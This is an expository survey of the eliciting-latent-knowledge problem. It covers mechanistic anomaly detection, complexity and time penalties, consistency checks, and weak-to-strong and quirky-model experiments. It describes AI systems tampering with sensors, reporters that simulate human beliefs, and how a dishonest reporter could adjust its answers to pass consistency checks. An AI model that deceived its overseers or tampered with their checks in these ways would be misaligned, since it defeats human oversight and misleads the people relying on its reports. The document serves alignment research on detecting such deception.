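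If there are ten possible actions at each step, 450,000 other plans differ from the original in exactly one of the 50,000 actions, and none of them would reveal the tampering. Someone who understood the device could change action 34,279 and also replace the stored hash with the altered plan's hash. The altered plan would then run and reveal the tampering. But nothing in a list of actions shows that these two changes must be made together, and a random guess at the new 256-bit hash would have about one chance in 10^77 of being right.

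Christiano's more general worry is that covert and visible tampering may be similar in an abstract way that the AI can represent, even though the individual actions look quite different to a person. A similarity measure that people can apply would then miss the connection, and developers would have to extract the AI's own measure from the model before they could use it.

A device that threatens the AI's own motors would look odd in a plan to guard a diamond, so people might reject the plan for that reason alone. Christiano also gives a more realistic case, in which the AI acts in a chaotic environment and a change at step 17 affects which actions are possible at step 140. Such a plan could be brittle without looking suspicious. If developers reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the tampering that remains will be brittle in this way.

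### Checking how a normal reading comes about

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, Christiano describes an approach he developed with Mark Xu that needs no examples of tampering. Developers collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that appearance. When the diamond appears safe in a new case, mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether the same explanation applies and flags the case if it doesn't.

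The appearance of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern to explain. Millions of pixels have to form the right image, different cameras have to show consistent views, and the object has to stay the same over time. In the trusted cases, this might happen because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even a perfect copy, with every atom in the right place, would be an anomaly. The arrangement of atoms normally persists because small disturbances don't break it up, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement behind.

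A realistic predictor might have a thousand separate reasons for forecasting a safe diamond. Christiano first considers a simple case with *N* reasons that never overlap and have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Developers choose a small number *ε* that they believe is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons, such as tampering. Any set of reasons *S* could then be the complete set of good ones if

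Σ *p*ₖ (over *S*) ≥ (1 − *ε*)(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

The detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. The table gives an example with invented figures and *ε* at 1%, so a set must cover at least 99% of the trusted cases.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Share covered without this reason | New case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | Accepted |
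| The lock stops a thief | 8.8% | 91.2% | Accepted |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.9% | 99.1% | Flagged |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.3% | 99.7% | Flagged |

The detector correctly flags the tampering without identifying it as tampering. It also flags the guard, a harmless reason, because any reason this rare could be a bad one. Christiano thinks such false alarms are manageable if developers can make *ε* small enough. The method also depends on how finely a set can divide the reasons. If a set could exclude any individual case, the detector could flag everything.

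This approach still relies on people's understanding to choose the trusted cases. They have to be right that tampering accounts for less than *ε* of those cases. If 2% of them contained an unnoticed fake, the table's detector would treat fakes as normal and accept them later. But nobody has to stage a theft, imagine an attack or understand the explanation, which can be a mathematical object too large for anyone to read.

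### When the AI should do something unusual

The main objection is that people will sometimes want the AI to protect the diamond in a new way. Suppose nobody attempts a robbery in any of the trusted cases, but later a thief breaks in and the AI stops them with a clever defence. The diamond then appears safe because of the defence rather than for the normal reason, so the detector may flag it just as it would flag tampering. A commenter on Christiano's post thought that wanting things done for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

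Christiano acknowledges that this is a severe problem but replies that an AI restricted to normal mechanisms could still be very useful, because it could find plans too complicated for people to understand as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. In some other uses of the method, people could examine whatever the detector flagged. That is not enough for the vault, where the reporter has to give the right answer in new situations.

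His proposed fix uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, their readings agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there, so any adequate explanation of those cases must include the link from the diamond to their agreement. For a new case, the detector searches for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little of their agreement as possible.

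If the AI has stopped a thief, the explanation of each reading must include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The link from the trusted cases then explains why the readings agree, so the detector accepts the defence. If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the explanation can be that the robber made both the camera and the plate look right, without the reason why the two agree. The detector then flags the case because the agreement is unexplained.

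The repair assumes that developers can break down a large network's computation into links that they can include or leave out. Christiano wrote in 2022 that whether the repair works depends on details of explanations that nobody had worked out, and that he and his colleagues had mostly set it aside until they had those details.

### Where anomaly detection stands in 2026

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, have tested simpler detectors on language models. Their *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes detectors based on attribution patching, a way of estimating how much each part of a network contributes to its output. These did not consistently outperform detectors that used only the network's activations. Later, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reported tests of many kinds of detector on models trained with deliberately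 modified data. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. The paper concludes that the technique may be adequate where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses will require further advances.

These experiments don't test the full proposal, because the detectors used statistical differences in the model's internal features instead of an explanation of why a model behaves normally. The detectors' mixed results show that this substitute is unreliable, but they don't show whether a real explanation would work better.

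Nobody yet has such an explanation for a large model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the center's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He adds that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and he can't say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but for now they are trying to understand why models perform well.

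David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why this is difficult. People often explain events by someone's goals. We expect food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there. We might explain a diamond on the vault's cameras by saying that a competent AI wants them to show one. That would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras, so a detector that accepted this explanation could not tell the two cases apart. But an explanation that doesn't mention goals might be impossibly long, especially if the AI hires people or builds other AI systems to do some of the work.

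The search for explanations could also waste resources on facts the model doesn't know. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity causes both. An explanation that included gravity would seem better, but the search would have to rediscover Newton's theory to find it, and might run out of resources before it reached anything relevant to deception.

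Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. In the discussion of the post, he says the Center can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

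He also describes there how explanations might help without a separate anomaly detector. Developers would use them to estimate the chance that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take control, unless it can do so in a way that investigators would miss. To cover that case, developers could ask about a much larger investigation, held at the most revealing moment with all AI systems shut down. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would be extremely valuable but not completely reliable. To make them completely reliable, he would need a way to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as to the observations, and he says the Center has spent little time on this recently.

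## The reply that training favours the truth when both fit the data

The replies about better teaching and better checks both depend on finding labels that the human simulator gets wrong. Developers would not need such labels if training had a strong enough inductive bias towards translation, because it would then tend to produce the direct translator even when the human simulator had the same loss. Constructed cases would only have to teach the reporter what people are asking about.

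### Why translation might be easier to learn

Optimists argue that the predictor has already worked out what happens to the diamond in order to forecast the video. The direct translator only has to look up that result, whereas the human simulator has to reconstruct what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is the most natural way to answer. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, many people who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of learning to game the loss. Christiano writes there that he has traditionally avoided relying on this expectation because he is scared that training will produce a model that predicts people's answers instead.

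The optimists also need the predictor's concepts to resemble ours, so that the reporter can easily look up the answer. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that they will. He calls a concept natural if it briefly summarises all the information about a part of the world that is relevant far away from it. A one-carat diamond has about 10^22 atoms, but its position, shape and a few optical properties are enough to predict how it will look to a camera across the room. Any system that predicts the camera's images would benefit from that summary, so many kinds of learner should arrive at it. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that, if this is true in a very strong sense, the result might be "alignment by default", because a system that learns without labels would already have a simple representation of what people care about.

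*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar concepts from his mathematical description of those concepts. It criticises the research's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Many systems could still learn similar concepts even if his mathematics is inadequate.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that reason by Bayes' rule and make the same predictions about what they will observe, but explain those observations with different hidden variables. It proves that certain simple conditions guarantee a faithful translation of one agent's variables into the other's, and that no more general conditions would guarantee it without further assumptions. If a person's concept of a diamond met these conditions, a faithful translation of it would exist however the other agent represented the world.

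This is of limited help with the vault, because the theorem assumes that the predictor and the person make equal predictions, while the dangerous predictor forecasts better than the person does. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so training might still find the human simulator. Even the broader hypothesis doesn't settle which reporter a network learns, because "what people will believe about the diamond" may also be a natural concept, and it would be useful to a predictor that has to forecast people's behaviour.

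### Penalising complexity

Developers can also add a bias of their own, by training the reporter to minimise

error on the questions + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes and both reporters fit them equally well, the penalty alone decides between them.

A penalty on complexity, such as one on the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, might favour the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain a person's concepts, the relationships among them and a method of inference, while the direct translator only needs to specify how each concept appears in the predictor. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of its model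 of a person.

Christiano and colleagues object that the simulator's complexity depends on the person, while the translator's depends on the predictor and has no obvious upper limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the translation can be short. It must be longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still for atoms or fields. They admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

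Their Game of Life example makes the comparison more precise. The people, who see only counts of live cells, recognise seven types of object. Two are catch-alls, "active" for patterns that grow and shrink at random and "stable" for those that stay still. The other five have more specific rules. Type E, for example, has 13 cells and moves along a row or column at speed 2. An active pattern emits one on 0.1% of steps.

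The human simulator stores these rules and looks for histories of objects that would produce the observed counts. The direct translator stores the exact arrangement of cells for each type of object. When asked whether there is an E at some place and time, it adds up the probability of every grid history in which E's arrangement appears there.

The translator's task is easy for small objects. The glider fits in a square of three by three cells, so nine bits are enough to describe it. But an arbitrary pattern filling a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells could take a million bits. The people's rule would hardly change, because a count of up to a million cells takes only about 20 bits. Doubling the width of the square would quadruple the bits needed for the pattern but add only two to the count. Beyond some size, the simulator is therefore the simpler reporter. It may also be faster, since the translator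 has to compare every cell in the pattern, while people's observations become coarser as their objects grow.

Such a pattern would require at most a million bits, and a regular one would need far fewer. The translator might also identify an object by its behaviour, for instance as the smallest pattern that moves along a row at speed 2. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for a predictor that represents the world as quarks. The reporter would specify a diamond as some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the Earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A search would then find a function that fits these facts and everything else people know about diamonds. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, so this description could be shorter than a complete model of a person. However, the human simulator also fits everything people know about diamonds, and Christiano and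 colleagues don't know whether there is a simple way to exclude it from the search.

They also suggest counting in the translator's favour the information it contains about the predictor, much as a dictionary between two languages contains information about both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor takes 1,000 million bits to describe, the translator 100 million and the simulator 10 million. The predictor and simulator are the simpler pair if each part is described separately, at 1,010 million bits against 1,100 million. But if the translator makes 95 million bits of the predictor's description redundant, the predictor and translator need only 1,005 million. The simulator doesn't shorten the predictor's description in this way, because it reads only the actions and the video and would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way. In practice, developers would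 penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors.

A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they weren't as expected, so that it worked with only one predictor. Storing those details takes a lot of space if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor that applied a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms could be huge and still have a short description. But it would also have to describe the starting positions of the atoms, including the atoms that make up people, and that isn't simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the method work, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

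### Penalising time

A penalty on computing time might also favour the translator, because the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question. The Game of Life objection applies here too, because a translator for a predictor with 10^13 variables may have to read a great many of them. But the strong human simulator's inferences can take a long time, while the translator reuses ones the predictor has already made, so Christiano and colleagues see more hope in speed than in simplicity. Their remaining objection is that the training cases may not be hard enough to slow the simulator down.

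A refinement applies if the predictor simulates events in order. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rip, because until then a person would believe the diamond was safe. Developers would therefore penalise the predictor's computation up to the point where the reporter reads it. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, to keep it from reading the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's calculations.

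But a reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still uncertain, but people are certain to think the diamond is safe. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It would answer "yes" once the camera was rigged, while the direct translator was still computing whether the theft would happen. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, the penalty favours it.

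A staged theft of this kind, correctly labelled "gone", would penalise the shortcut. The reporter could then use the same shortcut with the strong human simulator's conclusion in place of the observer's belief, and it would work until someone used a trick that people don't understand.

### Comparing answers across cases

Sam Marks won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest for a proposal that, unlike these penalties, compares the reporter's answers across cases. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later attempt. The tenth attempt is the first to fit entirely between two camera frames. It differs from the ninth by only about two thousandths of a second, and the direct translator's answers for the two are nearly the same. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in the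 first nine attempts but safe in the tenth. Developers could penalise such jumps between nearly identical cases.

Applying the penalty requires knowing which cases are nearly identical, and the obvious measure is how close the predictor's activations are. The Center objects that close activations may represent very different events. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations but reverses the meaning, so even an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly. The Center hadn't found a definition of continuity without this problem.

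Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler check that looks for odd statistical patterns in the reporter's answers. In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault's AI stops them. Over some set of cases, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Let X be a harmless-looking action that can help to disable the camera, such as reading one location in memory over and over. The predictor has learned this, and gives tampering a 49% chance when X occurs. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so they still give tampering a 1% chance. Both the predictor and the person give a successful defence a 1% chance and treat it as independent of tampering.

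The diamond looks safe if the AI tampers, defends it, or does both. When X occurs, the predictor gives this a probability of

1 − 0.51 × 0.99 ≈ 49.5%,

and the person gives it

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%.

The direct translator reports what the predictor believes, which is a 49% chance of tampering, a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and a 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5% chance of both.

The human simulator takes the forecast video from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of cases. In those cases it reasons as the person would. Tampering and a successful defence each had a prior probability of 0.01, and either would explain the video, so each now has a probability of 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%. The probability of both is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. Multiplying by 49.5% gives overall probabilities of about 25% for tampering, 25% for a safe diamond and 0.25% for both. Christiano and colleagues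 give 0.5% for the last figure, apparently because they left out the multiplication, but this doesn't affect their argument. If the two events were independent, with a probability of 25% each, they would occur together about 6% of the time.

The table shows how each reporter's answers would divide over 10,000 cases in which X occurs, if it answered in proportion to these probabilities.

| Answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
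|---|---|---|
| Tampering, and the diamond is gone | 4,851 | 2,463 |
| No tampering, and the diamond is safe | 51 | 2,463 |
| Tampering, and the diamond is safe | 49 | 25 |
| No tampering, and the diamond is gone | 5,049 | 5,049 |

According to the simulator, X makes both tampering and a successful defence about 25 times as likely as the person expected, yet the two almost never happen together. The pattern comes from the way people explain a surprising observation. Once one explanation accounts for it, they have no need of the other. In this example, the simulator's probability for both events equals the figure for independent events multiplied by

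*P*(person expects the diamond to look safe) / *P*(predictor expects it to look safe),

or about 1/25. If the person had overestimated the chance that the diamond would look safe, the ratio would be greater than 1 and the two answers would occur together too often.

A person can therefore detect the pattern without knowing what X does. They ask the reporter about X, tampering, the diamond's safety and its appearance in many cases, and count how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs. They find that the diamond looks safe after X far more often than they expected. They can infer that tampering and safety would be negatively correlated in a human simulator's answers, and penalise any reporter whose answers show that correlation. An honest reporter's answers might show some of it too, for example if the AI had the resources to tamper or to defend the diamond but not both. Christiano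 and colleagues reply that the correlation would still be more strongly negative in the simulator's answers.

### How a bad reporter could stay consistent

A bad reporter could hide the correlation. It would start from the simulator's answers, search for pairs that would look suspicious, and adjust them without changing what it says about the video. In the example, it could claim that both events happened in about 840 of the 10,000 cases instead of 25, and reduce the counts for each event alone. Tampering and safety would then appear independent, but the reporter would say that the diamond was safe in about 2,900 cases, when the true number is 100. By adjusting its answers further, it could make them look more consistent than the direct translator's.

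To do this, the reporter has to compute in which direction people are wrong about each X. The obvious way is to run the predictor on many cases and compare its forecasts with what people expect, but that would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model only slightly better than a person might reveal the same mistakes. If the person's model has size *N*, the better model 2*N* and the predictor 10^12 × *N*, then running the better model 1,000 times would take about one five-hundred-millionth of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

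Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that cheating is always easy. A single witness under questioning can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two witnesses in separate rooms have a much harder task, because each must fit their answers to the same story without knowing what the other has been asked. A reporter that answers many cases separately is in a similar position, and telling the truth might be the easiest way to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

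In 2021 the Center was most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond's presence at minute 10 and another its presence at minute 11, with a strong connection between them. The direct translator's two answers agree because of that connection, while the simulator's agree because it searched for a story in which diamonds stay where they are. Developers could prefer reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor, but they would need a precise account of what counts as the reason for consistency. The Center was still looking for one when it turned to anomaly detection.

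### Starting with a simple predictor

Several other entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed keeping the reporter honest from the start. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalise each reporter for differing from the previous one, rather than for being complex. Translation might be the simplest way to answer questions about the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update to keep translating. The Center says many machine-learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because switching to dishonesty would take a bigger change.

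This could work even where the Game of Life objection is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that specifying a human simulator takes 10,000 bits and updating the translator takes 500 bits at each step. After 100 steps the translator has grown by 50,000 bits and is far more complex than the simulator. But no single step favoured a switch, because updating the translator always took 500 bits, while switching to the simulator would have taken 10,000.

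The Center objects that a predictor may acquire a fundamentally different way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, one model might track moving objects and another individual cells, with no obvious intermediate. A predictor that tracks objects could begin to track cells as well, and give the new forecasts a weight of 1% in its average. Its output would change smoothly, but an honest reporter would suddenly need a second translation. If that translation took 40,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new part would take fewer. The result would be a mixed reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and predicts what a person would think about the rest.

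The predictor might make the transition easier by translating between the two representations itself. It could track most of the grid as objects and convert one important region to cells to forecast it in more detail. The reporter could then reuse that conversion. The Center replies that a predictor might improve more by devoting the same capacity to the new representation until it replaced the old one. This reply depends on the pessimistic assumption that translation is more complex than either way of predicting. The worst-case standard permits that assumption, but the Center does not estimate how often it would hold.

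### The Center's odds and its practical advice

Christiano and colleagues argued against all the simple penalties but were still fairly hopeful. At first, the hardest part had seemed to be finding any loss that preferred the direct translator. By the end of 2021 they thought several of their techniques dealt with the simplest version of that problem, and they no longer knew whether a fundamental difficulty remained. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would change their view of the problem within a year. After the contest, one of the Center's researchers put the chance of a complete solution at about a third. These are odds that some method works for every plausible predictor, so we can't infer from them how likely an ordinary method is to fail on a particular one.

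Christiano and colleagues hoped partly that it might be enough for honesty to be useful to a bad reporter. For instance, the reporter that stops early when people are sure to be fooled may still translate when it can't take that shortcut. If people knew which shortcuts it used, they could remove them and keep the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force most bad reporters to contain such a translator.

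They also describe what they would do if given a powerful AI with unrealistically little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so if one reporter raises an alarm that a person would not have raised, it is probably the one to believe. Some contest entries proposed the opposite, selecting reporters that agree with each other. The Alignment Research Center objected that, if training favours certain simulators, those simulators will agree with one another and so benefit most from such a rule.

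If each of ten reporters has an independent 20% chance of being honest, the probability that at least one is honest is about 89%. If all ten succeed or fail together, it is still 20%, so training several helps only if they differ in ways that affect their honesty. Christiano and colleagues would vary the penalties, network designs, training algorithms and sources of data. They would train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor couldn't reliably predict what the human judges could detect. But they warn against rewarding reporters for raising alarms or merely for being different, because an alarm would then no longer mean that a reporter had detected something. If they had time, they would also test each method by giving it weaker training data and comparing its answers with those of people who had not supplied any labels.

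They think it plausible that these measures would work in practice when the predictor only represents the world in unfamiliar terms. They expect the measures almost certainly to fail for a large enough predictor that does its own learning or planning as it runs. Such a predictor might train a small model of the objects in the vault to speed up its forecasts. The reporter would then have to extract the information the small model has learned, which it could do by training a second reporter inside itself. That inner training could produce a human simulator again unless developers found a way to extend their penalties to it.

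## First disputed point: do reporters go beyond what their trainers understood?

Arguments about inductive bias are predictions about what real networks will learn, and experiments can test some of these predictions. Optimists predict that a reporter trained on questions people can answer will also correctly answer questions they can't, as long as the predictor represents the answers internally. Critics of constructed cases fear that the reporter's answers will be correct only within the limits of what the constructors understood.

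A reporter in an experiment might copy its trainers' mistakes. It might correct those mistakes but still give only answers that people could have worked out, as a strong human simulator would. Or it might correctly answer questions that no person could have answered, which is what the vault's owners need and would be good evidence of a direct translator. But experimenters can only score answers they can check, and they usually know the right answer because somebody understands it. Nearly all the experiments therefore test whether a reporter goes beyond its training labels, which is much easier than going beyond human understanding.

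### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, trained the small model on correct answers to a task and then had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

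(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size |
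| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

A student can beat its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right about 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student agrees with it on 80, including all 60 that the supervisor got right. The student has copied 20 mistakes and corrected the other 20, so it scores 80. If the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling while copying half of the supervisor's mistakes.

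Burns and colleagues found this kind of partial copying on every task. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues expect that simple training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and no gain over it.

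Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which seems to favour the optimists. However, the students' pretraining had taught them a great deal about predicting people and nothing about predicting small language models like their supervisors. Burns and colleagues regard this as a major difference from the problem they care about, in which humans are the supervisors, and they tested what happens when the supervisor is easy to predict.

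In one test, they built the supervisor from a subset of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with an equal number of random, unpredictable ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they gave every question an extra sentence stating the supervisor's answer. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

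They also added a term to the loss that favors the student's own confident predictions over the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the question stated the supervisor's answer, recovery with the same term averaged only about 5% and varied widely between tasks.

These tests support the critics' view that a network will simulate its supervisor when that is easy. But the labels in these tests contained the supervisor's mistakes, whereas in the main version of the vault argument the labels are correct.

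Some of the students' success may also come from their earlier training text, since the internet contains many correct answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues checked this with images. AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, labelled 40,000 photographs. The student was a probe on a DINO network, which had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels.

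So the student did not become a copy of its supervisor, which was wrong about 43% of the time. This need not conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a few patterned mistakes were enough to put the simulator ahead, because that calculation assumed a small initial preference for the honest reporter. Here, AlexNet's mistakes are presumably difficult to reproduce from DINO's features, which amounts to a large preference for learning what the photographs show.

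Later mathematical work supports this explanation. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one for a given student. In the simplified networks of *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student first learns the simpler components of the teacher's answers, and training stops before the more complicated ones have changed much. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, and proves limits on the student that depend on its supervisor's accuracy and calibration.

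*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two possible explanations besides early stopping: the student may have greater capacity than its teacher, or it may be trained with stronger or different regularisation. It then studies a simple regression in which student and teacher have the same capacity and the student trains to the end. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a student cannot improve the rate at which errors fall with more data if its teacher is already optimally tuned. If the teacher is badly tuned, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate even though the teacher's error never falls to zero.

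If students filter out only the mistakes they find hard to represent, the vault's owners can't count on the same protection, because their predictor may represent human mistakes very well.

### Correct labels for easy questions

Experiments with correct labels are closer to the main argument about constructed cases. Researchers train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from people's attempts to solve them. They trained models on up to 50,000 easy puzzles, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000.

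Training on easy chess puzzles often improved performance well beyond the training cut-off, up to a rating of 1,500 or more. But on the hardest puzzles, the trained models did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so imitation of mistakes can't explain this. The models may have learned what the solution to an easy puzzle looks like. The chess result is not a general rule, because large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range of difficulty.

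Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, added a second difficulty, a model that gives false answers. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 of these models, using eight base models and 12 datasets.

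The hardest test trained a probe on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and applied it to Bob's hardest quarter. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe that saw only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

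So the model still contained the correct answer while giving a false one, and a simple probe could often recover it. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say instead. For Mistral 7B, using varied prompts instead of a single template lowered the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%.

This is good evidence that a probe need not follow a model's output, but much weaker evidence about whether a probe would follow its constructor. Alice is the constructor here because her answers are the labels. She is also right about the hard questions, so a probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would get the same score as one that had learned the truth. Telling them apart would require some hard questions that Alice gets wrong but whose correct answers are represented in the model.

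Roger and colleagues' tampering benchmark comes closer to this. In the trusted training cases, the measurements always match the truth, so a classifier can learn to predict either one. The measurements look good in every test case, and the classifier must distinguish cases with a real diamond from those where tampering produced the readings. A classifier that has learned to predict the measurements cannot reliably do this.

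Roger and colleagues compared two simple baselines with four methods designed for the problem. One of the four looks for cases where the measurements disagree, such as a vault that is shiny enough but not hard enough. Such a disagreement suggests that tampering partly failed, and a probe trained to recognise these cases might also recognise tampering that succeeded.

All four special methods beat the baselines on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that none came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but in their summary table they report that four nearly matched it. On the stories about deceived auditors, three of the methods helped but remained far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, which means they tended to rate faked successes above real ones. They had learned a feature that correlated positively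 with the truth in the trusted stories but negatively in the rest.

In another of the four datasets, the classifier had to tell correct computer programs from incorrect ones that passed all their tests. None of the special methods beat the baselines there. But the underlying model predicted the tests poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and may have lacked the information needed to identify the wrong programs, so this failure is weak evidence about reporters.

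### Probes that learn a different feature

A probe may also learn something that is neither the truth nor its trainers' opinion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for methods that use no labels. The best known of these, contrast-consistent search, completes each question with "yes" and then with "no", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. It minimises

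[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

summed over all the questions. The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation, and the second discourages hedging.

The objection to consistency checks applies here because any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy both terms. As a simple example, let *h* be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has the minimum loss, zero, but gives no information about the answer.

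The theorem shows only that such probes exist, so the Google DeepMind team also tested which ones training finds. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The unsupervised methods often learned to tell which word was present, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt stated the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

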